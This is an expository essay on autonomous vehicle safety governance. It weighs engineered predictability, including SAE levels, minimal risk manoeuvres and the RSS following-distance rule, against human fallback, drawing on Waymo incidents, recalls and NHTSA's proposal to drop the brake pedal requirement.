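# Engineered Predictability and Human Fallback in the Governance of Autonomous Systems

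## What a fallback is and who can perform it

An automated system performs a task by itself within some range of conditions. Eventually it meets a condition outside that range or one of its parts fails, and its fallback is the person or mechanism that must then take over. Engineered predictability means building the machine so that it behaves within known limits and reaches a safe state on its own. Human fallback means keeping a person available to take over, advise or veto. Many systems combine the two, and people disagree about how far to rely on each. The most detailed vocabulary for this problem was developed for road vehicles, and a power cut in San Francisco shows why it is needed.

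On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then proceeds in turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car also sends a person a request for confirmation before it moves. The blackout produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and local reporters wrote of blocked intersections. Waymo suspended the service until Sunday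 evening and directed the fleet to pull over and park.

A car at a junction where the traffic lights are out can proceed by rule, stop, ask a remote person, or hand over to a qualified person in the driver's seat if there is one. Developers generally program driverless cars to stop when they are unsure, according to a second Fortune article (2025). This is reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but many cars stopping at many junctions can get in the way of emergency vehicles, and Waymo gave avoiding this as one reason for parking its fleet. Asking a remote person has a similar weakness. Waymo set up its confirmation checks early in its deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages, but they ran into trouble when a large part of the fleet needed an answer in the same few hours.

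### The driving task and the levels of automation

The standard definitions come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers and lawmakers both use. It defines the driving task as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing where and when to travel. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform that whole task on a sustained basis.

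Most such systems work only within an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which their makers designed them. SAE International gives the example of a feature for low-speed traffic on fully access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings. The edge of a domain is not always sharp. If the lane markings fade for a short stretch, a system may continue by using its map or following the car ahead, and this need not count as leaving the domain. If they stay faded, it needs a fallback. The ADS itself determines which case applies, so whether a vehicle "stays within its limits" depends partly on how well it detects them.

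Fallback, in the strict sense, is the response when an automated driving system leaves its domain or a failure stops it from driving reliably. Either a person takes over and drives on, or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The automatic manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to this state is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Despite the name, the risk is not always low, because the vehicle may stop in its current lane or on a hard shoulder as well as at a depot. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced the June 2026 adoption of the first global rules for automated driving. A May 2026 amendment to those rules, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, had replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more modest "fallback to a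 mitigated risk condition".

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and three of them matter most here:

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and takes over at once whenever necessary.
- At Level 3 the ADS performs the whole driving task and the user need not supervise it, but must respond when it issues a transition demand, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request.
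- At Level 4 the ADS performs both the driving task and the fallback within its domain, and anyone on board is a passenger.

Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help whenever one is needed. A Level 3 car may be able to pull onto an empty shoulder by itself, but it remains Level 3 if it depends on a person in any case that calls for a minimal risk condition. Vehicles at either level may also have a failure mitigation strategy, a last resort that typically stops the vehicle in its path. It is used when a Level 3 user never responds, or when a catastrophic fault, such as the loss of main and backup power, disables a Level 4 system altogether.

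### The people who might step in

A Level 3 system relies on a *fallback-ready user*, a person who is qualified and able to drive and is receptive to a transition demand or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. Being receptive requires less than continuous watching. SAE International compares it to noticing a fire alarm, which people do without monitoring the alarm beforehand. A *safety driver* continuously supervises a test vehicle and intervenes when needed. A car designed for Level 4 remains Level 4, rather than becoming Level 2, when it carries a safety driver, because the level describes the intended product.

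A *remote assistant* gives information or advice from a distance while the vehicle's own system keeps driving. If a car stops for a large object in its lane, the assistant might see through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to go ahead. A *remote driver* steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance.

| Arrangement | Who drives while the automation is on | Who performs the fallback |
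|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Driver and system together | The driver, immediately |
| Level 3, user in the car | The system | The fallback-ready user, who becomes the driver |
| Level 3, user elsewhere | The system | The remote fallback-ready user, who becomes a remote driver |
| Level 4 | The system | The system |
| Level 4 with remote assistance | The system | The system, sometimes with a remote assistant's advice |
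| Level 4 design under test | The system, while a safety driver watches | The safety driver, if the system does not cope |

Waymo's confirmation checks look like remote assistance, and under SAE International's definition a remote assistant does not perform the fallback. The broader term "human fallback" still has to include remote assistants, because in practice the trip may depend on them. A car waiting at a junction for an answer obstructs other traffic, even if it is in no danger of hitting anything.

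The table shows who is supposed to act, but it is no evidence that they can. SAE International acknowledges that a manufacturer assigns a level according to its design intent and that no set of tests can conclusively verify it. Under SAE's definitions, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020), two specialists in human-automation interaction, object that the levels start with what the machine does and leave people with whatever remains, a practice that researchers call leftover allocation. They compare this to a two-person assignment in which only your teammate has the instructions. You know only that your teammate may stop without notice, that you must then finish the job at once, and that any failure will be entirely your fault.

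Their objection is mainly to Level 2. SAE International can fairly reply that it publishes a vocabulary and imposes no requirements. But regulators and manufacturers build on that vocabulary, so I don't think the objection is a quibble about words.

 Wherever they treat an assigned role as a proven ability, it applies.

### Control by design and direct control

The SAE levels cover only driving. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, draw a more general scheme from United States policy on autonomous weapons and automated vehicles. They distinguish two ways people control a machine. *Control by design* happens before the machine operates. People specify what it should do, verify its software and hardware, and test the machine until they can trust it to behave reliably and predictably. *Direct control* happens during operation, when a person acts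 on the machine. Firlej and Taeihagh call this "hands on the wheel" for cars and "finger on the button" for weapons.

Direct control comes in degrees. A person is *in the loop* when the system depends on their continuous action or, for a weapon, applies force only on their command. A person *on the loop* lets the system act but can override it, usually as a last resort. With people *out of the loop*, the system acts without human input and nobody can override it. Remote control can be either of the first two kinds. A drone pilot who flies the aircraft throughout is in the loop, while an operator who watches several driverless cars and can take over one of them is on the loop.

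The boundary between on the loop and out of the loop is the hard one to draw. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon whose operator has a veto but very little time to use it, and ask whether it is under human control. They conclude that someone has to specify when a person can actually override the machine. A Level 3 car raises a milder form of the same problem. Its user may override the system at any moment but has no duty to watch the road, and so may not know when to override it.

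Control by design corresponds closely to engineered predictability, and direct control to human fallback. The two can be complementary, because an override works only if a designer has provided one. Firlej and Taeihagh give the example of California, which by 2018 allowed cars without a driver on board provided that a remote operator could take over. This required both a person and a two-way communication link that engineers had to build and maintain. Firlej and Taeihagh found that American states treated a driver's physical presence mainly as a temporary safety backup, to be dropped as the technology improved.

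### Three meanings of "predictable"

Much of the case for relying on design rests on the word "predictable", which people use for at least three different properties.

One is *conformity to a specification*, which means that the system does what its designers wrote down for a given condition. Waymo's rule for dark signals is such a specification. Conformity is easiest to check when engineers can list the conditions and test each one. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that software which learns from experience in operation cannot be tested exhaustively, because its behaviour changes with what it takes in.

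Another is *an estimable failure rate*. This requires knowing how often a system will fail over many uses, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. An engineer may know that a component fails about once in a million uses without knowing which one. Such an estimate applies to the conditions it is based on. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) therefore want any success rate for an automatic fallback to come with a confidence interval and a statement of the conditions and faults it covers.

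The last is *motion that other people can anticipate*. Shinde and colleagues use "predictability" only in this sense, and define it as how well affected road users can foresee a vehicle's near-future behaviour before they must commit to their own response. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers judge what a car will do next mostly from how it moves. The car need not drive like an average human, but if it brakes inconsistently or fails to yield where people expect it to, they may hesitate or react badly, even when it has broken no traffic rule.

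A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A car that stops at a dark junction until it receives confirmation may be following its specification while the driver behind has no idea why it has stopped. A car that drifts slightly above the speed limit with the surrounding traffic is easy to anticipate but violates its specification. A vision system may have a well-measured error rate even though engineers cannot predict which images it will get wrong.

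The blackout also shows how an estimate can fail when conditions change. The confirmation procedure had seemed to work in smaller outages, when few cars needed help at the same time. The citywide outage caused many cars to request help at once. A failure rate per car, however carefully measured, would not have revealed the problem, because the whole fleet shared a limited capacity for answering requests.

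### How conventional car safety counts on the driver

Cars without automation have a human fallback, the driver, and engineering standards take the driver into account when rating hazards. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Shinde and colleagues explain that engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. *Severity* is how badly the event could hurt people. *Exposure* is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. *Controllability* is the chance of avoiding harm "through the timely reactions of the driver", in four classes from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

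Together, the three ratings determine how demanding the system's safety requirements must be. If two faults are equally severe and equally likely to matter, the one that an ordinary driver can correct receives less demanding requirements. The driver's reaction thus serves as a safety component.

SAE International gives the example of a faulty brake caliper that makes a car pull to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2, the driver notices and either steers back or switches the automation off. At Level 4, the automated driving system has to recognise the deviation, correct it and continue in a restricted "limp-home" mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition. Because the Level 4 car can't rely on a driver to handle the fault, somebody had to foresee it, build the detection and the response, and show that they work.

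Controllability as the standard defines it cannot apply directly to such a car, because there is no driver whose reactions an engineer could rate. Classing every hazard as uncontrollable would rate a vehicle with a good automatic fallback no better than one with none. Shinde and colleagues propose keeping the logic of the scale but measuring the vehicle's ability to switch to a fallback in time instead of the driver's ability to react. They would also measure how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a developer of driverless trucks. They offer the proposal as a supplement for standards bodies to consider, and it is not part of ISO 26262.

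The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) observes that countries regulate human operators and their vehicles under separate systems, neither of which suits a vehicle operated by software. Driving tests examine a person who can be expected to cope with a fault in the car, and vehicle rules have been able to assume that such a person is present.

Removing the driver therefore leaves a gap in the safety argument that the old rules did not need to cover. A manufacturer can fill it with evidence that the machine will reach a safe state by itself, even after a fault that nobody listed. Or it can keep a person in the driver's seat or a control room, but it must then provide evidence that this person will notice the problem, understand it and act in the time available.

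## The case for engineered predictability

People who favour engineered predictability want the machine itself to fill that gap. In their view, a car that sometimes needs a person to take over is an unfinished product. They think its maker should either finish it or keep it out of situations it cannot handle.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) describes what can otherwise go wrong. A self-driving car reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who starts guiding it through. Partway along, the radio link degrades and the operator can no longer control the car properly. The automated system cannot carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre either, because its makers never designed it for a construction site. The car might hit a worker, or brake as hard as it can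 and cause a rear-end crash. Brettin and colleagues think such a vehicle would most likely fail any safety requirements and could not go on the road without a safety driver. One of them works for Vay, a company that offers remote driving, so the group has no obvious motive to disparage remote operation.

Supporters also doubt that people make good backups. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the example of automated emergency braking, which overrides the driver when a crash is imminent. The system has to act faster than a person can react, so handing the decision back to the driver would defeat its purpose. The engineers' argument depends only on some hazards leaving too little time for anyone to respond. Experiments would have to determine how quickly drivers can take over in less extreme cases.

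Finally, people can inspect a design before it endangers anybody. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), writing for the driving-automation company Mobileye, make this case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They want a "white-box" model of safe driving that engineers and regulators can read and check. The usual alternative is to collect driving data until it shows that the system is safe. They calculate that this would take roughly 30 billion miles if the target is one death per billion hours of driving, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count. They add that if a car kills someone, people will need to know why.

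### Restricting where the machine drives

The simplest way to make a machine predictable is to narrow its operational design domain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, relies on such limits when it exempts driverless vehicles from standards written for cars with drivers. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency used to set any conditions once, for the whole life of an exempted vehicle. Now it can issue an "operational authorization" that fits the system's current abilities. A small, low-speed deployment in one area can grow into something quite different, and NHTSA can change the terms as the technology improves or safety problems appear.

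To set the boundary, Brettin and colleagues propose that a vehicle should operate only where it can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself. Operators of remotely driven vehicles tend to choose routes mainly by network performance, but nobody can guarantee a radio link. If the vehicle can always stop itself acceptably, a lost connection is another fault it can handle. Engineers then have to demonstrate the reliability of the stopping manoeuvre, which they can build and test, rather than that of the network.

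Restricting the domain has a commercial drawback, though. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves argue that a business based on driverless cars needs cars that can drive "everywhere" rather than in a select few cities. Developers will therefore always face pressure to widen the domain, and each expansion needs its own evidence.

### Duplicate parts and an independent checker

Parts fail even on well-chosen roads, so designers duplicate them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing subsystems to be able to detect any given object. Suppose each subsystem misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 32,000. If the misses are independent, both subsystems will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check the one-in-32,000 figure for each subsystem against recorded data, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect to need about 100,000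 hours of it.

Multiplying the failure probabilities works only if the subsystems fail for different reasons. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare, which distorts a camera image, and manhole covers, which can produce false radar reflections. Neither is likely to cause an error in the other kind of sensor. For two cameras facing the same low sun, the multiplication greatly overstates the protection.

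The same reasoning applies to computers, power supplies, brakes and steering. A car with one steering motor cannot pull onto the shoulder after that motor fails, even if its software has chosen a good spot. A driverless car therefore needs a second way to compute, brake and steer, at least long enough to finish the manoeuvre.

Duplicate hardware doesn't prevent bad decisions, because two working computers running the same faulty logic will make the same mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, from *nominal safety*, which is whether the car makes safe decisions when everything is working. They note that a car with perfect functional safety "can still crash into everyone and everything".

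One response is to let a second, simpler program check the main planner. In the *simplex architecture*, which *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites, a complex controller does the everyday work while a simpler one, which engineers can verify thoroughly, stands by. A monitor switches to the simpler controller whenever the complex one is about to take the system outside a region that the engineers know to be safe.

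Rueß and Burton define this region mathematically. Let S be the set of situations that engineers have identified as safe, and let EB be the emergency braking manoeuvre. The manoeuvre is safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that starting it from any situation in S keeps the car in S. Proving this for one manoeuvre is far easier than proving that a planner always drives well. The checker only has to detect when the car is about to lose its last safe option, and then take that option.

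### A following distance that engineers can prove

A checker needs precise rules to apply. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), their attempt to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or proceed as if others will yield just because it has the right of way. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in by traffic can't stop other cars from steering into it.

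The rule about hitting from behind leads to a minimum following distance. Imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. For a moment the car behind has not responded and, in the worst case, is still accelerating. Then it brakes too, though perhaps less hard. The gap was large enough if both cars come to rest without touching:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

- d is the minimum gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
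- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that response time.
- b_r is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_f is the hardest braking that the rule assumes of the front car.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the distance the front car travels while it stops, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

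Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the rear car needs a gap of 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. With a response time of 2 seconds, it needs 40 + 4 + 72 − 25 = 91 metres, about 50 metres more.

These values are illustrative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the real ones, perhaps with different values for wet or icy roads. They expect an automated car to respond faster and brake more effectively than a person. If the rear car could brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the 40-metre gap would shrink to 22 metres.

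The proof that the rule works is by induction. The car begins with a safe gap. If the gap becomes too small, the car must keep its acceleration to a or less during the response time, and then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees that no collision happens before then, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too small. The car can also work out its response to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit, which greatly reduces computation.

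*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to confirm that the rule for cars following one another prevents any collision within the model. It also converted the model into Python code while preserving the proof, and derived monitors that measure how closely simulated cars match the model.

The guarantee holds only if the model's assumptions do. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a rear car keeping the 40-metre gap could, in the worst case, hit it at about 6 m/s. For extra safety, regulators could assume harder braking, but only up to a point. As the assumed braking grows without bound, the formula's last term disappears, the required gap rises to 65 metres, and the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally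 under that assumption. The guarantee also depends on accurate perception, because the formula takes the distance and speed of the car in front as given and can't protect anyone from a vehicle that the sensors have missed.

### From a failed sensor to a standstill

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a motorway, in the lane beside the hard shoulder, when its long-range forward radar fails. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

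The car must first detect the fault, either because the radar has stopped sending data or because its data no longer agree with the cameras'. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 6 metres if detection takes 0.2 seconds. A radar that freezes and keeps reporting an empty road is harder to catch than one that stops sending data, which is a good reason to compare sensors.

Next, the fallback controller calculates what the car can still do safely. If the cameras are reliable up to 80 metres, a car travelling at 30 m/s is going too fast to stop within that distance. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², it needs 127.5 metres, so it must slow to about 23 m/s. Half a second after the fault, the controller begins to slow the car. It brakes gently, at 2 m/s², because there may be traffic close behind, and the car takes another 3.5 seconds to reach the lower speed.

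The controller also has to choose where to stop. The side sensors show that the shoulder is clear, so the car signals, moves across and brakes to a halt. If the move takes 10 seconds, the car stops about 25 seconds and 470 metres after the radar failed. It then switches on its hazard lights, applies the parking brake and reports its position. If the shoulder had been blocked, the car might have continued slowly to the next exit, or stopped in its lane if it could not safely go that far.

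This is a *fail-degraded* design, in which the vehicle keeps driving with reduced ability after a fault. A *fail-safe* design brings the vehicle to a controlled halt straight away. A *fail-operational* design has enough duplicate or alternative equipment to continue at full performance, so a car with a second long-range radar could finish its trip. One vehicle can combine these designs, for example with fail-operational brakes and fail-degraded sensing. A fail-safe design needs the least equipment but offers the least choice about where the vehicle stops.

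Shinde and colleagues would judge how quickly the car responds against the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the time between a fault and the harm it could cause if nothing intervened. They would record when the car detected the fault, when it began the fallback, and when and where it stopped. The time available depends heavily on the scene. If the last good radar reading showed a stationary queue 150 metres ahead, the car would have to start braking at 4 m/s² within 1.25 seconds. A car that began braking after 0.5 seconds would stop with 22 metres to spare, while one that took 2 seconds would hit the queue at about 13 m/s.

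Shinde and colleagues also distinguish the fallback engineers designed from the one a vehicle can achieve in a particular place. They sort fallbacks into four classes, from seamless transfer to no workable fallback. A car may have a high class by design but drop to a lower one when parked vehicles block the shoulder or sun glare blinds a camera. If tests support a class one step below the one claimed, the developer should qualify the claim, test further or restrict the operating domain. If the gap is two steps or more, they would reject the claim for those conditions unless the developer changes the design or the domain.

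Some recent evidence suggests that recovery can be harder than detection. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor designed to detect when a vehicle can no longer complete its route, and examines 30 failed runs with randomised faults. The fallback switched on in all 30 but was not enough, while detection was late or missing in only 9. The monitor generally detected the problem, but the fallback controller could not always get the vehicle out of it in dense traffic. Because these counts cover only failed runs, they do not give an overall success rate, but they suggest that better detection is of limited use without a better fallback.

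### The brake pedal as a hazard

Supporters of engineered predictability argue that a brake pedal in a driverless car can be dangerous, even though many people would feel safer with one. In June 2026, NHTSA based a proposal partly on this argument.

Since 1995, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135 has required a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA announced a plan to drop both requirements for vehicles that no human will ever drive. Automated vehicles that keep manual controls would still have to meet the existing rules.

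In a driverless car, the person who can reach the brake pedal may be a child or a passenger stretching their legs, rather than a driver who should be watching the road. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a passenger could press the pedal and interfere with the automated system. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* quotes the agency's concern about "intentional or unintentional misuse by a vehicle passenger".

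NHTSA would replace the brake pedal requirement with further requirements for the vehicle itself. Onboard systems would have to operate the brakes, so a vehicle that could brake only on an outside signal would not qualify. The required stopping distances would stay the same, but testers would measure them from the electronic command instead of from the push of a foot. The parking brake would still have to hold mechanically for five minutes on a 20 per cent slope, so that a power failure could not release it. The brake warning light would have to be visible to every passenger.

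A car could pass all these tests and still brake at the wrong moment. Another law firm's summary, Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), reports that NHTSA acknowledged the proposal does not cover whether a vehicle brakes appropriately in a given situation. The agency is developing separate performance requirements for that.

NHTSA extended the comment period to 26 August 2026 (NHTSA, 2026), and some commenters objected to the proposal. AAMVA (2026), the association of American and Canadian motor vehicle administrators, asked the agency to wait. It argued that police and fire crews have long relied on manual controls to handle vehicles in emergencies, especially disabled ones. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, went further and asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal (*NHTSA FMVSS 135 TTD Comments*, 2026).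 It wants minimum standards and tests for driverless vehicles before anyone adjusts the old rules to accommodate them.

The critics also noticed that NHTSA expects passengers to have some way to tell the car to stop, but leaves the design to each manufacturer and takes no position on how the car should respond.

The misuse argument is persuasive against a pedal that acts directly on the brakes, but much weaker against a stop button that sends a request to the automated system, which can then choose a sensible place to pull over. But such a button is useless once the automated system has failed, which is the case that worries AAMVA. NHTSA's argument justifies denying passengers casual access to the brakes, but not denying all access to a firefighter standing beside a disabled car.

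### Software that nobody fully specified

The argument so far depends on engineers knowing what their machine will do. But driving systems commonly use neural networks that learn to recognise objects from examples, and nobody writes a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

Rueß and Burton regard this as a break with traditional safety engineering, which assumes that a responsible person can take over, that the system always behaves the same way in the same conditions, that its surroundings are well defined, and that its specification is complete before anyone uses it. They argue that none of these assumptions holds for AI systems of this kind. A neural network may fail on an input unlike its training data, or change its answer after a tiny alteration to an image, which for some networks can be a single pixel.

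The usual reply is to surround the learned parts with simpler ones. RSS, for example, applies to a car's actions regardless of how the planner produced them, so the checker will block any acceleration that would violate the safe distance, even if a learned planner proposes it.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) takes a similar approach to perception. Several AI models interpret the scene, and a voting step discards results that differ sharply from the rest. A separate monitor checks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, it switches the car to a detector that uses geometry instead of learning. This detector might not identify the object ahead as an overturned trailer, but it can still detect that something is in the lane.

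This defence is stronger for planning than for perception. Given the distance to the vehicle ahead, checking the car's next move is arithmetic. Perception is harder to check because the monitor must judge whether a scene is unfamiliar, and that judgement can also be wrong. Making the monitor more sensitive reduces the number of real problems it misses but causes more unnecessary interruptions. Voting helps less if the models were trained on similar data, since they may all miss the same thing.

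With learned perception, engineers can at best offer an estimated failure rate and simpler machinery that limits the damage, not conformity to a complete specification. Rueß and Burton want engineers to reduce the uncertainty to an acceptable level rather than give up on safe AI, though they acknowledge that the methods for doing so are immature. They also count the human fallback among the sources of uncertainty, so their criticism gives little support to the idea that adding a driver would solve the problem.

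### Stopping in the wrong place

Nearly every fallback described here ends with the vehicle stopped, which is dangerous in some places. A car that stops in a live motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train.

*Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that even a completed minimal risk manoeuvre can leave a vehicle in an unacceptable state. In earlier work, several members of Brettin's group simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that the strategy was unsafe under their assumptions.

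Driverless vehicles have already caused trouble at fire and accident scenes. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about what he called a clear pattern. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, driverless vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) took the letter to be aimed mainly at Waymo, which was then running driverless vehicles in 11 US cities. The Transportation Trades Department cited the same letter, adding that road crews and paramedics depend on "predictable, compliant vehicle behavior". The minimal risk manoeuvre is not to blame for the whole pattern, which includes failures to recognise a scene as well as stops in bad places.

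Engineers have a reasonable answer to part of this. Brettin and colleagues say that stopping without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car should look for a place where stopping reduces the danger, and under their criterion it should not drive where it could not find one. Railway crossings are fixed and mapped, so designers can program the car not to enter one until there is room on the far side. They can also give it enough backup equipment to roll clear if something fails halfway across.

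Morrison also treats this as a design problem. In the letter, which Carrier Management (2026) quotes, he calls the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes "a functional insufficiency". He tells developers to concentrate their resources on fixing it, but does not ask them to put drivers back in the cars.

Emergency scenes are harder than railway crossings, however, because they appear without warning and can grow around a car that has already stopped. A quiet kerb may be a good place to stop until firefighters need the space ten minutes later. The car then has to move again, possibly following a firefighter's hand signals or with the fault that made it stop still present. The manoeuvre ends at standstill, so it has no step for this. *Automated vehicles* therefore considers what happens next, when the car either rejoins the traffic or is accompanied to a place of repair. If the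 car cannot work out which is safe, somebody else has to decide.

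## The case for keeping a human in reserve

Supporters of human fallback begin with cases where the machine has no instructions left to follow and the situation keeps changing. They want engineers to build the best automatic fallback they can, but they don't expect it to cover every situation. A person can reason about a situation that nobody planned for, and a person's mistakes tend to differ from the software's.

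### Situations nobody listed

In autumn 2026, American police cars formed a rolling roadblock, driving slowly in formation to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and moved briefly onto the hard shoulder, until officers closed that gap too. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* lists eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any. A human driver who had never seen a rolling roadblock would probably still work out that the police did not want anyone to pass.

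Engineers can write a rule for rolling roadblocks, but adding rules one at a time may not be enough. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, explains why in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Suppose a fleet meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If there are ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles, engineers can find and fix all ten. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, nearly every surprise will be new, and each fix will remove only a hundred-thousandth of the problem. Nobody knows how closely real roads resemble the second case, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about this question.

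In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies automation and has advised NHTSA, compares people and machines by the kind of thinking a task requires. She argues that machines do well at skills such as holding a steady course, and at following rules when somebody has written the right one, but that people do better when no rule fits and they must reason from general knowledge or long experience.

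Cummings gives an example in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In June 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise began a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. Its software predicted that the other car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the junction, where the other car hit it. Cummings concludes that such systems lack "judgment in the face of uncertainty".

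She wrote this in 2023, and the software has improved since. Mondaq (2026), which publishes law firms' briefings, mentions an open-source family of driving models from the chipmaker Nvidia that reason through a scene step by step. Better reasoning would reduce the number of situations the software can't handle, and might eventually invalidate this part of the argument. The rolling roadblock suggests that this had not happened by late 2026 in a fleet of several thousand cars.

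Neither Koopman nor Cummings thinks that just any available person can serve as the human fallback. Cummings ends by asking regulators to set "reasonable operating boundaries", which is a form of engineered predictability.

### Faults that every copy shares

Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas if one human driver misjudges a flooded road, drivers in other cities can still judge theirs correctly. In May 2026 Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. In July it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, sometimes because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Two further recalls in November each appear to cover all 4,488 of its vehicles.

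A person can catch errors that a second copy of the software would repeat. Suppose the software mishandles one in 10,000 junctions where a police officer is directing traffic. A person who catches nine in ten of these errors reduces the rate to one in 100,000, provided that the person's lapses are unrelated to the software's errors.

That proviso is hard to meet. Fog hampers both eyes and cameras, and someone who sees the road only through the car's cameras shares their blind spots. People may also relax because the software is usually right, which would make them less likely to catch its remaining errors.

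Shared software also has an advantage, because one repair can reach every car faster than any training course could change the habits of several thousand drivers. One of the November recalls followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic. The Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

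But repairs can fail across a whole fleet too. In December 2025, Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The same passage mentions a feature meant to keep the cars from holding up buses, which suggests that a rule suited to one situation may have caused trouble in another. Waymo issued a software fix, but most of the violations known to NHTSA happened after Waymo had called the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

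### The rescues that nobody counts

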